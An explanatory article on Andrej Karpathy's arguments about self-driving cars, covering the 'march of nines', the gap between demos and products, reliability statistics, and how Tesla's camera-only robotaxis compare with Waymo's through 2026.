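# Andrej Karpathy on Tesla, self-driving and the "march of nines"

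## What Karpathy has said, and why he calls self-driving unfinished

Andrej Karpathy is a computer scientist who led artificial intelligence at the carmaker Tesla from 2017 to 2022. His team trained the neural networks behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more ambitious driving software. In podcasts, talks and posts since then, he has tried to explain why self-driving cars, which could already amaze a passenger in the early 2010s, have not replaced human drivers. He sums up the reason as a "march of nines", meaning that each tenfold cut in a system's failure rate takes about as much work as the one before.

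Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hired Karpathy in 2017 from OpenAI, the AI company where Karpathy was a founding member. Karpathy left Tesla in July 2022. *The chief brain behind Tesla's acclaimed self-driving program is out* (Hetzner, 2022) described the program he left as well behind its promises. Tesla had spent at least a year trying to merge its separate software for highways and city streets, and the company itself warned that the car might do the "wrong thing at the worst time". Karpathy played down his part, pointing to the hundreds of engineers on the Autopilot team. He has first-hand knowledge of Tesla's engineering up to 2022, but is an outsider on everything else, including Waymo, Tesla's main American rival. He has said he knows no specifics about Waymo's system.

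### Supervised and driverless

Tesla sells cars to private owners and sells FSD as an add-on. The software relies on cameras, an approach Karpathy pioneered at the company, according to Electrek's *Tesla's former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* (2025). The version on sale, FSD (Supervised), can steer, brake and follow a route, but a licensed driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. That makes it Level 2 on the industry's 0-to-5 automation scale. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, sells rides. Its cars use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and they are Level 4 because they drive with nobody at the wheel within areas the company has chosen to serve. In June 2025, by Electrek's count, Waymo had over 1,000 vehicles in California, Arizona and Texas.

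A passenger may hardly notice the difference between a supervised car and a driverless one. *Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes an Uber ride to an airport in a Tesla whose driver never touched the steering wheel, though the car could not legally have gone without him. The word "robotaxi" adds to the confusion. Strictly, it means a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver at the wheel. Tesla launched a "Robotaxi" service in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, ready to press a kill switch. In February 2026 it told California's regulator that its service there ran on FSD (Supervised) with a licensed driver behind the wheel, according to a filing quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026).

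Karpathy's main statements on all this are:

- 29 October 2022: a long conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy* (2022), three months after he left Tesla, with stretches on camera vision, autonomous driving and his departure.
- January 2024: an essay, *Self-driving as a case study for AGI*, which treats automated driving as an early example of how society absorbs automation.
- 5 September 2024: an episode of the podcast No Priors, *The Road to Autonomous Intelligence with Andrej Karpathy* (2024), in which he compared Tesla's approach with Waymo's.
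- June 2025: a talk to young founders at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, *Software Is Changing (Again)*.
- October 2025: an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the source of the "march of nines" in the form discussed here.
- November 2025: posts on X. One praised the FSD in his new Tesla, as Benzinga reported in *Tesla's Former AI Lead Andrej Karpathy Compares FSD's 'Flawless' HW4 Drive* (2025). Another predicted that self-driving would "visibly terraform" outdoor spaces, with fewer parked cars and more room for people, in the words that Briefly's *The computer scientist who coined 'vibe coding' says self-driving cars will 'terraform'* reproduces.

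All of these predate his current job. After Tesla he returned to OpenAI for a time and then founded Eureka Labs, an education company. In May 2026 he joined the AI company Anthropic, as Mark Haranas (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*.

### A perfect ride in Palo Alto

Karpathy's distrust of demonstrations goes back to one that went perfectly. A friend who worked on Google's self-driving project took him for a drive around Palo Alto, California. The car drove on highways and ordinary streets for about half an hour, and nobody had to intervene. Karpathy has given different dates for the ride, though his argument doesn't depend on the year. In the Y Combinator talk he said it was in 2013. Four months later he told Patel that it was "2014 or something like that", but also that he was joining Tesla at the time, which would make it 2017.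 He calls the car a Waymo, though the project, begun in 2009, took that name only in 2016, as its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov recalled in an interview with the investment firm a16z.

He came away thinking that self-driving was imminent. That inference is easy to make because we make it about people. A driving examiner watches a learner for a short time and then licenses them to drive on every road in the country. This works because the examiner can safely assume that someone who copes with a junction on a dry morning will also recognise a flooded road, or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way, but nobody could assume that of the software.

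Rough arithmetic shows how little the ride could prove. Suppose it covered 15 miles. In June 2025 Electrek put FSD at a few hundred miles between "critical disengagements", serious cases in which a human has to take over, and thought true Level 4 would need tens of thousands. If a human has to take over once every 300 miles on average, at random points, the car will still complete a 15-mile ride without a fault about 95% of the time. A car that errs once in 400,000 miles, Patel's rough figure for a human driver, will almost always do the same. One perfect ride therefore gives a passenger almost no way to tell which of the two cars it was, and the evidence is even weaker if the host picks the route. To be 95% confident that a car errs less than once in 400,000 miles, a tester would need about 1.2 million miles without an error.

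The same calculation applies to Karpathy's delight with his new Tesla in November 2025. He told Patel that a demo one can interact with is "a bit better" than one prepared for show, and an owner who drives the car daily gathers more evidence than a guest. Still, a car that needs its driver to intervene every few hundred miles would usually complete a single drive flawlessly.

### From demo to product

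Karpathy calls this problem the "demo-to-product gap", meaning the distance between a system that works when shown and one that people can rely on every day. A slide from his Y Combinator talk, which Shawn Wang (2025) recorded in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, reads "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In Python, a programming language, "any" gives true if at least one item on a list is true, while "all" gives true only if every item is. A demo therefore needs only one good run. For example, a group of San Francisco tech workers got ChatGPT to drive a Toyota Corolla around a parking lot, as Slashdot reported in *Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (2026). The result is striking for a general-purpose chatbot, but it shows only that the system can work at least once.

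His argument has three premises. A demo covers a small and mostly easy part of the conditions a product will meet. Real-world conditions then expose many "pockets of behavior that need patching", each of which takes work. Where a failure would have serious consequences, the developer has to patch these pockets before release, because customers can't be left to find them. A good demo is therefore weak evidence of how much work remains.

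The arithmetic above confirms the first premise. For the second, Karpathy relied on his five years at Tesla and gave Patel no list of pockets. His testimony is reasonable, but a listener can't check it. The third is too strong if "all" is taken literally, because human drivers fail too and a company can launch once failures are rare enough. A company can also shorten the list, as Waymo did by launching in chosen areas before its cars could drive everywhere. Tesla kept the list long and left a person in the driver's seat to deal with whatever was still on it.

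Tesla's choice also helps to separate two causes of delay that Karpathy tends to mention together. One is technical difficulty, meaning how many situations the system must handle and how hard each is to get right. The other is the harm a failure could do, which determines how good the system must be before anyone will release it. Tesla sold FSD for years while it still made dangerous mistakes, because an attentive driver could catch them. Having that driver left the technical problem unchanged but reduced the harm from errors, which lowered the standard for release.

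The gap between a demo and a finished product can also appear when little is at stake. In the Y Combinator talk, Karpathy described MenuGen, an app he built that makes pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. He had a demo running on his laptop within hours, but adding logins and payments and putting the app online took another week. No one would have been hurt if MenuGen had failed, so high stakes do not create the gap. They do help explain why closing it takes decades for cars, though it is hard to say how much. Patel suggested that a big part of the time went on basic perception, meaning getting a car to recognise what is in front of it. If he is right, much of the delay came from immature technology and comparatively little from the long list of rare cases. Karpathy said he was not sure he fully agreed, but his reply was about what today's language models can do, and he never said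 how much of Tesla's time had gone on each problem.

### What would count as done

Patel had begun by asking why it had taken a decade to get from cool demos to cars on the road. Karpathy objected that self-driving is "not even near done" and that it began more than ten years ago. Carnegie Mellon University, he said, already had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986, 39 years before the interview. He would consider the work done when there is "self-driving at scale" and people no longer have to get a driver's licence.

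Other endpoints give very different numbers. If the finish is a driverless service that the public can hail in one large city, Waymo arguably reached it in Phoenix in 2022. That was nine years after Karpathy's ride in 2013, so by that count Patel's "decade" was about right. It was also 13 years after Google's project started and 36 years after the Carnegie Mellon truck.

Neither finish line is wrong, but they measure different things. Licences would disappear only after driverless cars had become cheap, legal and available nearly everywhere, and after people had stopped wanting to drive. Cars could be far safer than any human driver for many years before that happened. So when Karpathy calls self-driving unfinished, he is talking about deployment at least as much as about how well the cars drive. The shortcomings he listed for Patel were the small number of cars on the road, a service that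 did not pay for itself, remote staff whom the passenger never sees, and open questions of law and insurance. Only some of these concern driving skill. He also granted that the technology had "crossed a threshold where it kind of feels real", and in June he had told the Y Combinator audience that it was definitely going to succeed.

The choice of endpoint also affects how wrong the forecasters were. Karpathy told Patel that in 15 years in AI he had heard "very reputable people" repeatedly get their predictions wrong. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *Self-driving car bets* (2023), remembers the mood around driverless cars differently. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023, and then made about a dozen similar bets because so many people were willing to take the other side. He put the chance at 60% that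 April and below 50% by 2018. He lost, and in hindsight thought that 30 to 40% would have been a sensible estimate in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as his own 60%.

He denies that the field as a whole was wildly overoptimistic. Almost everyone he talked to found 50% too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He argues that the usual evidence for hype is weak, because Musk is only one person, headlines don't include probabilities, and investors can rationally pay a lot for a modest chance of a huge market.

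This testimony is useful because willingness to bet is better evidence of belief than a press release, but the sample is small and drawn from people who chose to argue with an optimist. Musk was not alone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has pointed to Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project and once hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son would not need a licence. Urmson later said that they would join the roads slowly, "over the next 30 to 50 years".

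Urmson's hope used the same test as Karpathy, whether people still need to learn to drive, and by that test he was off by decades. Christiano's test was driverless rides in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. In July 2023, in the comments under his post, he gave a median of two and a half more years for that, which would make his original bet late by about that much. He agrees with Karpathy on the engineering. He also writes of a big gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", and admits that he underestimated it from outside. But a miss of two or three years on a seven-year forecast is an ordinary error. The field fooled itself badly only if it is judged by the promise that nobody would need to learn to drive.

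## The march of nines: does each nine cost the same?

Karpathy measures the work of closing Christiano's gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" in nines of reliability. He told Patel that a demo that works 90% of the time is "just the first nine", and that a second, third, fourth and fifth follow, each of which "is the same amount of work". In his five years or so at Tesla, he said, the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", though he wasn't sure of the number.

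Karpathy said that each nine takes the same amount of work, though people often retell this as a claim that each is harder than the last. The mistake is easy to make because equal work brings less and less visible improvement. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine failures from every hundred attempts, while going from 99% to 99.9% removes fewer than one. Yet both steps remove nine tenths of the remaining failures.

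### Where the phrase comes from

Counting nines is much older than self-driving. In *five nines*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, Zimmer traced the expression to 1961 for the purity of chemicals. Zimmer traced its use for reliability only to 1992, when the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted a network that would be available 99.999% of the time. Mandel (2005) replied that he felt sure science fiction had used such phrases earlier, but he had no citation. Engineers usually use the term for the share of time that a system is available. QNX, which makes operating systems, gives the example of a machine that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair. It is available 99.9% of the time, or "three nines".

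In spring 2021, while Karpathy still worked at Tesla, Musk set a goal of eight nines for city driving in a tweet reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Tesla “trying to get probability of no injury above 99.999999% of miles”*. On an earnings call in July 2026, Musk said that "what we call the march of nines" was the only thing really holding back the growth of the robotaxi service, according to the transcript from Tesla (2026). The "we" suggests that people at Tesla commonly use the phrase, but it isn't clear whether Musk or Karpathy used it first. Neither of Musk's remarks includes Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work.

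### What constant work implies

The number of nines is a logarithm:

nines = −log₁₀(failure rate)

A system that fails once in 10 attempts has one nine of reliability, one that fails once in 1,000 has three, and one that fails once in 300 has about 2.5. If each nine takes the same amount of work *w*, then total work *W* divides the failure rate by 10^(*W*/*w*). A team working at a steady pace would therefore reduce its failure rate exponentially. In January 2025, Musk praised "exponential improvement" in FSD, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (2025). On Karpathy's account, improvement can be exponential and still take many years to produce a finished product.

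Karpathy didn't estimate how long each nine takes, but his remark that Tesla went through two or three nines in five years implies roughly 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine. At that pace, the failure rate halves every six to nine months, and going from 90% to 99.999%, which is four more nines, takes about 7 to 10 years.

The same pace gives a forecast for FSD. By Electrek's rough estimates from June 2025, FSD still had to go from about 300 miles between critical disengagements to about 30,000. Those two nines would take 3.3 to 5 years, so FSD would get there between late 2028 and mid-2030. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Tesla was aiming for an earlier date, the second quarter of 2027, to offer unsupervised FSD in customers' cars. Limiting it to Robotaxi zones makes that target easier to meet, as Waymo's choice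 of areas did for Waymo.

### Ninety per cent of what?

All this assumes that everyone is counting in the same unit. Patel's rough figure for a human driver, one mistake every 400,000 miles, is 5.6 nines per mile but 4.6 per ten-mile trip. Patel also put it as one mistake every seven years, but an ordinary American, who drives about 13,500 miles a year, would take about 30 years to drive 400,000 miles.

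Journalists and executives also switch units. Fortune (2025) noted that 99.9999% of flights land without incident, and wanted Tesla and Waymo to demonstrate something similar. For a robotaxi, that could mean one incident in a million miles or one in a million rides, which at ten miles a ride is ten times as strict. Musk's 2021 tweet used miles, with no injury in 99.999999% of them, or one injury per 100 million miles. *Elon Musk predicts Tesla cars will be able to self-drive* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that he later used time, forecasting cars that would drive themselves for an entire year. On the 2026 call, he gave the same eight nines as his ideal without giving a unit.

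Measuring progress in trips instead of miles makes little difference. Switching from miles to ten-mile trips takes one nine off every figure, so the number of nines gained between two dates stays the same. The definition of a failure matters much more. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crashed about once every 57,000 miles, according to The Next Web in June 2026. Two months earlier, International Business Times' *Elon Musk Amplifies Tesla FSD Safety Data as 7x Safer Than Humans* (2026) reported Tesla's own figure for FSD (Supervised), one crash every 5 to 7 million miles. That figure covers the software together with a human who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

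| What counts as a failure | Miles per failure | Nines per mile | Nines per ten-mile trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD driver has to take over in a serious case (Electrek, 2025) | about 300 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Tesla robotaxi crashes in Austin (The Next Web) | 57,000 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Human driver makes a mistake (Patel) | 400,000 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Car crashes with FSD on and a driver supervising (International Business Times) | 5–7 million | 6.7–6.8 | 5.7–5.8 |
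| Someone is injured, Musk's 2021 goal (CleanTechnica) | 100 million | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Depending on the definition of failure, Tesla's software has between two and a half and nearly seven nines per mile. Karpathy gave Patel neither a unit nor a definition, so nobody outside Tesla can check his "three nines or two nines". His figures don't fit a per-mile measure very well. If FSD had started at 90% per mile and gained two nines by 2022, it would have gone 1,000 miles between failures, which is better than Electrek's estimate three years later. He may have meant a smaller unit, such as a single junction, or the 90% may only have been an illustration.

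### Why the cost might stay constant

The best argument that each nine takes the same amount of work is that engineers fix the most common failures first. Suppose that, ranked by frequency, each kind of failure is half as common as the one before it. Each time engineers fix the most common remaining kind, they halve the failure rate, so every three or four fixes add a nine.

But that depends on the shape of the list. Suppose the second kind of failure is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth, the tenth a hundredth, and so on. Failures become rarer faster at the start of this list than on the first list, but much more slowly later on. The first nine takes about 6 fixes, the second another 55 and the third another 550. So Karpathy's rule is partly a claim about how quickly the kinds of failure become rarer, and the variety of odd situations on real streets seems closer to the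 second list.

The rule may still hold, because engineers don't have to fix every oddity by hand. Tesla's software is a neural network, and one round of training on new examples can improve its behaviour in thousands of situations, including some that nobody had listed. Better tools help in the same way. If each round of training deals with ten times as many kinds of failure as the last, each nine takes the same amount of work, even with the long list. That is possible, but it requires the team's productivity to keep growing.

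The engineers also have to find the failures, which become ten times rarer with each nine. A large fleet helps a great deal. In October 2020, Musk said on Tesla's *TSLA Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) that about a million cars were giving feedback on "weird corner cases" that simulation could not supply. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's First Times Square FSD Billboard Pushes Safety Stats to Millions* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Tesla was advertising more than 15 billion miles driven with FSD on a billboard in Times Square. A failure that happens once in 100 million miles would have happened about 150 times over that distance.

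So Tesla probably encounters enough rare events, but it still has to find those 150 moments in 15 billion miles of mostly uneventful driving. With each further nine, the same number of examples is spread over ten times as much driving. If people did the sorting, their work would also grow tenfold, so keeping it constant requires software that does nearly all the sorting.

### Proving a rare failure rate

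Showing that a nine has been reached is harder still. If a car fails once in *N* miles on average, its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is about *e*^(−*n*/*N*). That chance drops to 5% when *n* is about 3*N*. So to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in *N*, a tester needs about 3*N* miles with no failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7*N* miles, and a second raises it to about 6.3*N*. Each additional nine multiplies these distances by ten.

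Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, concluded in *Driving to safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. One of their examples, quoted by Smith (2018) in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are slightly better than human drivers takes much longer, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart.

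Tesla's 15 billion miles are more than 50 times that distance, but they can't settle the matter because a driver was supervising and the total combines many versions of the software. Strictly speaking, each update creates a new system with no miles of its own, although a tester who knows how little has changed can reasonably carry over some confidence from the old one.

Tesla's driverless record is far shorter. On the July 2026 call, Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, reported 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" and called this a "huge validation" of the company's approach. By the 3*N* rule, 380,000 miles without such an incident show only that they happen less than about once in 127,000 miles. A human driver who makes a mistake every 400,000 miles would have a 39% chance of the same perfect record, and one who makes mistakes twice as often would have a 15% chance.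 The result is good news for Tesla, but it doesn't show that the cars are as reliable as human drivers, let alone that they have reached eight nines.

It does look much better than a crash every 57,000 miles. A car with that crash rate would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of going 380,000 miles without a crash. Some of the difference may be real improvement. But the two figures don't count the same events, because "notable" is Tesla's own category and Elluswamy set aside reports in which someone else had hit a stationary Tesla.

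A developer needs less driving if it measures something more common than the harm it cares about, such as near misses or minor collisions. It then has to assume that fatal crashes fall in proportion to these events. That assumption becomes less reliable as the common failures disappear, because the crashes that remain may have different causes.

### What would have to grow

For each nine to take the same amount of human work, almost everything else has to grow about tenfold with it: the miles a company can learn from, the software that searches them and the testing that confirms the result. At Karpathy's pace, that means tenfold growth every 1.7 to 2.5 years, which is plausible for a young service. Musk said in July 2026 that robotaxi miles were growing by more than 10% a week, a rate that would increase them tenfold in under six months. If that continued, Tesla would pass RAND's 275 million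 driverless miles around the end of 2027. Growth like that rarely lasts, though, and a month earlier The Next Web had described a shrinking fleet, with Tesla putting off aggressive expansion until the next version of FSD was ready.

A proper test of Karpathy's rule would need one definition of failure, applied to similar roads over several years, and a record of the effort involved. Tesla's published figures don't meet this standard because the kind of failure counted and the degree of supervision vary between them. California has long required companies that test self-driving cars there to report how often a human took over. Those reports come closer, but each company has its own policy on when its test drivers should step in, and the reports don't include how much work went into the software.

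Without data on effort, even a perfect exponential decline in failures would not prove that each nine costs the same. If a company doubles its spending while failures keep falling at the same rate, its nines are getting more expensive. Tesla's spending is not flat. It expected to invest more than $25 billion in 2026, much of it for factories and robots but some for AI computing.

Karpathy's evidence also comes from the early nines, when failures were still common enough for test drivers to encounter them regularly. It is plausible that each nine took the same amount of work in those years. This is much less certain for the sixth or seventh nine per mile, when a developer's cars may drive millions of miles before producing a single failure to learn from.

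## Tesla against Waymo: his comparison and how it has fared

Karpathy has long expected Tesla to come out ahead of Waymo. On the No Priors podcast in September 2024, he said that "Tesla has a software problem, and I think Waymo has a hardware problem", and that software problems are "much easier". He granted that Waymo looked like the winner at the time, according to Business Insider's *Waymo and Tesla have opposite problems* (2024). But he expected Tesla to be the company "actually at scale" and earning most of the revenue in ten years, a forecast that can be checked in 2034.

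Tesla had already sold millions of cars, and once its software could drive them unsupervised, copying it to each one would cost almost nothing. Waymo's software could already drive without a human driver, but each additional car needed expensive equipment. The argument works only if cameras are enough for unsupervised driving, the cars Tesla has sold can run the finished software, and Waymo's equipment and operations stay too expensive to deploy widely.

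Tesla's software problem is "easier" only in the sense that a solution would be easier to spread. Reaching that solution is the march of nines, which Karpathy himself describes as slow work. Waymo's hardware problem is largely a matter of money and factory capacity, and manufacturers have a lot of practice at making electronics cheaper.

He repeated the comparison to Patel in October 2025. After admitting that he didn't "know anything about the specifics of Waymo", he said it had "an early start because you can package up so many sensors", while Tesla had "the more scalable strategy".

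### Are cameras enough?

Karpathy argued at length against extra sensors on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022. Brad Ideas' *Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* summarises his case. He argued that each extra sensor costs money, but that the added complexity is a bigger problem because it makes the software harder to write, the data more expensive to handle and the supply chain riskier. He also cited Musk's maxim that "the best part is no part". This is a good argument against sensors that add little, but it doesn't show that lidar is one of them.

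Tesla uses lidar, but only while gathering data. A car with lidar can record how far away things are, and engineers can then train a neural network to judge those distances from camera images alone. Customers' cars need only the cameras. This training can teach a network to get more out of an image, but it can't recover what the image never contained, such as a pedestrian hidden by fog.

Waymo replied to the camera argument in August 2026, when it wrote in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* that cameras "aren't enough". Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings to the millimetre, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo also gives its cars detailed maps, and a separate safety system checks every path the main software proposes. Waymo's record shows that a car with all this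 equipment can drive well, but it can't show that cameras alone would fail, because Waymo has not run its driverless service with cameras alone.

Tesla's robotaxis are a more direct test. Tesla began removing their safety monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company. Dan O'Dowd, who campaigns against Tesla's driving software, told Business Insider in 2024 that Tesla had "nothing approaching a self-driving car", but that is no longer true.

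It is harder to say how safe the cars are. Motorhead counted 24 crashes in federal reports over nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, or about one every 80,000 miles. The crash rate seems to have fallen over time, though Motorhead saw a worsening trend. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports Tesla's announcement on 3 September that it had passed one million unsupervised miles. Eighteen of the crashes happened by the end of August, which is about one every 55,000 miles. The other six happened in September, when the fleet drove roughly another million miles, which is about one every 160,000. Six is a small number, and late reports may add to it.

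Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, published in October, looks better still. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, the fleet had driven 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) by 18 October without injuring anyone, while human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes. But Motorhead's count includes a driverless crash that put someone in hospital. Even if that crash is added to Tesla's count, a fleet with the human crash rate would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of having one injury crash or none. That assumes nine is a fair estimate for the places and hours Tesla chose, which excluded midnight to six in the morning.

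Tesla has driven too few miles to judge its rate of serious-injury crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 0.21 such crashes per million miles, so an average driver would be expected to have less than one over Tesla's 3.1 million miles. Waymo's own rate is about 0.01 per million miles, or 95% lower, over 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026.

Waymo compiles those figures itself, but outside researchers have also found a safety advantage. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers. Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate than that of human drivers. Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury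 crashes, though that is a different measure. Another limit, noted by Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

So cameras are enough to run a driverless taxi service in chosen areas, which was an open question when Karpathy spoke in 2024. Nobody has yet shown that they are enough to match Waymo's safety or to drive everywhere and in all weather.

### The cars Tesla has already sold

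Karpathy was right that Tesla's customers would supply an enormous amount of data. They drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) in 2025, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of safety evidence for regulators. That is more than seven times Waymo's driverless total since 2020. Yet Waymo removed its drivers years before Tesla did, with far less driving. It makes up some of the difference with simulation, which covers tens of billions of miles, and with an AI "critic" that searches real and simulated drives for bad behaviour. Tesla's data may still prove decisive for the rarest failures.

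The two companies' software has also become more alike. Understanding AI's *Elon Musk wants to dominate robotaxis* describes how both made little use of neural networks at first and later came to rely on them. In 2019 Karpathy predicted that Tesla's hand-written rules for planning would "quickly plateau", and FSD version 12 later replaced them with a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. Waymo has moved to fewer, larger models but keeps its separate safety check.

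That makes one of his reported claims doubtful. According to Times of India's *Tesla's former AI boss*, he argued after a Tesla drove itself from coast to coast that Waymo could not do the same because its system is modular. The report is second-hand and may overstate his claim. The coast-to-coast drive is also only one run, though it is a much longer demo than a drive around Palo Alto.

The other half of the premise is that Tesla can turn the cars it has sold into driverless ones by updating their software. Karpathy's test drive in November 2025 counts against this because it was in a new Model X with HW4, the newer of two generations of Tesla's onboard computer. The car was running FSD version 13, and he wrote, "Perfect drive, no notes." Benzinga reported that on city streets it squeezed past oncoming cars in tight lanes, overtook buses and handled a four-way stop. Blockchain News added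 that it avoided construction and timed its left turns around oncoming traffic.

By his own rule about demos, this drive shows only that the car can do all these things at least once. It doesn't resolve the concerns that had the US road safety regulator investigating 2.88 million Teslas at the time, after reports of traffic violations and crashes with Tesla's driving software in use.

His comparison with his old car is more useful, because he had driven that one for longer. He found the new car "noticeably better than what I'm used to on HW3", the older computer. Owners with HW3 couldn't download the improvement, because version 13 was exclusive to the newer computer, according to Not Tesla App's *What’s Coming in Tesla FSD V13*. A neural network has to fit on the car's computer and run fast enough to steer the car, so for owners of older cars, Tesla has a hardware problem too.

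Tesla had also not made privately owned cars driverless by October 2026. Its driverless fleet has grown largely through a new vehicle, the Cybercab, which has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. By late November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, 285 of them in a single day, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Riders had spotted only 518 of them on the road. Tesla can clearly build robotaxis quickly, which is an advantage over Waymo, but Karpathy's argument relies on a different advantage, the free upgrade.

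### The people behind the cars

Karpathy told Patel that an empty driver's seat is "a little bit deceiving". He said there were "very elaborate teleoperation centers" behind the cars, so "we haven't actually removed the person, we've moved them". He wasn't sure how much the people in these centers took part in the driving. He also suspected that Waymo avoids parts of cities with a poor signal, though he added that he was "just making stuff up".

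Four months later, Waymo disclosed more about these staff in answers to US Senator Edward Markey. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). They advise the car in uncertain situations but do not steer it. About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that one American team, which responds to crashes and other incidents, can also move a stopped car.

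The ratio of cars to agents slightly overstates Waymo's automation, because not all 3,000 cars are moving at once. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that means about 1,200 cars were moving at a time, or 17 for each agent. Even if every agent spent the whole shift helping moving cars, one at a time, the cars would drive without human help about 94% of the time. Waymo has therefore eliminated most of the labour of driving and shifted a small part of it to the agents.

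This doesn't show how much the cars depend on that small part. A car might ask for help once a day or once an hour, and Hawkins (2026) reported in *Robotaxi companies won’t say how often remote operators intervene* that no company will say which. Human advice can also introduce mistakes. The companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office said that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car cast doubt on this.

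Karpathy's description fits Tesla better than Waymo. Of the companies Markey questioned, only Tesla said it allows remote staff to control the car. Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue on its own before the operator took over. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, include no such case. The five crashes are little evidence of how often Tesla's staff drive remotely, but they show that staff sometimes take over from the software.

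### Can Waymo afford to spread?

In October 2025 Karpathy said Waymo had "very few cars" because they were "not economical". The year before, Kevin Chen, a former software engineer in the industry, had given Business Insider a fuller list of costs: the sensors and computers, map upkeep, and the money needed to own a large fleet.

These costs have not stopped Waymo from growing. It had roughly 700 cars when Karpathy appeared on No Priors. By October 2026 it had 4,000 to 4,500 in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 and has borrowed $5 billion, part of which will pay for them. The target for the end of 2026 is 8,000 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), so the fleet would have to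 nearly double in ten weeks.

Growth paid for with debt doesn't prove that the rides make money. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Tesla's robotaxis will also drive empty miles, since any taxi has to travel to its next passenger.

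The price of sensors matters less for a taxi than Karpathy's argument suggests, because a taxi drives so many miles. Waymo's February figures imply that each car drives about 190 miles a day, with about ten miles driven for each ride. If the extra equipment cost $50,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, and lasted five years, it would add about 14 cents per mile, or $1.40 per ride. In a private car driven 13,500 miles a year, the same equipment would cost 74 cents per mile. Leaving out lidar therefore made sense for the cars Tesla sells to the public, but it gives Tesla's taxis a much smaller advantage.

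Tesla is still the smaller operator. In October, Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest" after Tesla's cars drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in a week, against Waymo's 406,000. But *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) pointed out that he was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average from the spring. Tesla's growth has also been uneven. In one week in September, its active fleet in Austin fell to eight cars, according to *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026). By 2 December, Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis, according to a count cited in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari).

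| | Waymo | Tesla | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 4,000–4,500 (October 2026) | over 1,300 (December 2026) | Herger; Kothari |
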